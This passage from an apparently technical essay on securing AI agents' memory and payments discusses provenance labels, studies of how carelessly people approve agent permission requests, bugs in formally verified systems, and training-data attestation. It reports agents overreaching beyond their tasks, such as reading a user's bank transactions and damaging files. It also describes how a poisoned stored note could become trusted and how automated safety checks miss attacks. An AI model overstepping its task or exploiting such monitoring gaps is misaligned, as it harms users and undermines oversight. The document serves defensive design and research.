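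The rule has no effect in a store with a single writer. If the purchasing agent writes all its own notes, the rule would make a difference only if the store recorded the web page as the writer of any link the agent extracted from it.

### What people approve

Several designs, including PerMIT and TMA-NM, end by asking a person to decide and treat the click as trusted, so their rules allow the action even if the person clicks without reading.

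Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people catch a bad request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

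These results fit the other evidence, although Anthropic published them to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, such as one showing a command like `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code the file contains.

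Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry on a simulated day of errands. The agent sometimes went beyond its task, for instance by reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who reviewed every action approved 96 of 238 such actions, or 40.3%. Some of these actions were fairly innocent, such as a phone call to the airport, which 30 of 34 people allowed. Without that call, the rate falls to about 32%.

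Letting people write rules in advance didn't help. Yan's rule-writing group could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed everything. The study is small, and the comparison isn't fully randomised because Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately.

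One remedy is to ask less often and leave more of the work to software. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. But the check is itself a language model, so its error rate comes from testing, and no proof covers it. In a separate test, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

For payments, the request could show the old account, the new one and where the new account number came from, but this information may not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents, and many ran tests and inspected the output without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they were good at finding the defects in a task. Calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had is a better check because the answer depends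 on whether the new account is real.

### Where verified systems go wrong

Even with correct labels and careful approvals, the running code may differ from the model that somebody proved correct. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

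| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, the tool accepted incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs is strong evidence that the proofs were worthwhile, since mature unverified systems have many. But small pieces of unverified code undid some of the benefit. In Verdi, a client could put a line break and a second command inside a record's name, and the server would run that command. The verified code could not prevent this because the error happened before the request reached it.

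A memory monitor has similar code at its boundaries to read tool results, save labels to a database and load them again. If a software update drops the label column when it copies the store, and the monitor treats entries without labels as trusted, the March note becomes trusted even though no step in the formal model allows this.

Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes a similar case about Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers still introduce bugs when they implement it. Antithesis sells testing tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

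Code extraction narrows this gap by generating the program from the verified definitions. Verdi's developers wrote their proofs in the proof assistant Coq and extracted OCaml code from them. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, they still had to trust Coq, OCaml, the operating system and a thin layer of handwritten code. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues instead proved that the implementation follows an abstract state machine. Neither method covers the handwritten layer, where most of the bugs were.

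Testing can complement the proofs in practice. Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit, which focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. For an agent's memory, conformance testing could record every write, retrieval and payment with its labels, then check that the formal model allows each step. This would catch the lost label column when the March note came back with a different label, but only if a test run included that update. Louck's exhaustive tests of the gate would miss the fault because they supply the labels directly.

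### Knowledge in the model's weights

The language model also has knowledge that never passed through the monitor. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. In simplified form, each step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ, xₜ),

where θₜ stands for the weights, xₜ for a batch of training text, η for the step size, and ∇L for the direction in which the model's error on that text grows fastest. Every step starts from weights that all the earlier text has shaped. Under Denning's join, the final weights therefore get the combined label of the whole training set. If the model recalls an account number from training, no narrower label is available.

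Stored notes can also end up in the model's weights. If the company trains its model further on the agent's notes, the model may learn the account number from the March note. Deleting the note afterwards wouldn't remove the number from the model.

Training-data attestation applies methods for securing software supply chains to model training. The developer signs a statement containing hashes of the training files, the training code and the finished weights. If the developer is honest and the system that ran the training is sound, a verifier can learn which files were used and confirm that the weights in use are the ones that training produced. The signature alone can't show that the list of training files is complete.

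Repeating the training and comparing the results would be a stronger check, as with reproducible builds. For large models, this is expensive, and the results may not match exactly because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time.

Even a complete and accurate list of training documents doesn't show which document led to a particular answer, or whether that document was true. The direct way to test a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers, much like setting the document's variable to zero in a provenance polynomial. This is impractical for a large model trained from scratch, but more realistic for a short fine-tuning run on a company's notes if the company kept the weights from before that run.

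The best available safeguard is to give the model's recall no authority, as the *generate* function and He and Yu's roles already do. An account number that the model recalls then can't go into a payment unless a labelled source or a person also supplies it. The model's training can still influence which of two approved accounts the agent chooses, unless the policy also restricts that choice.
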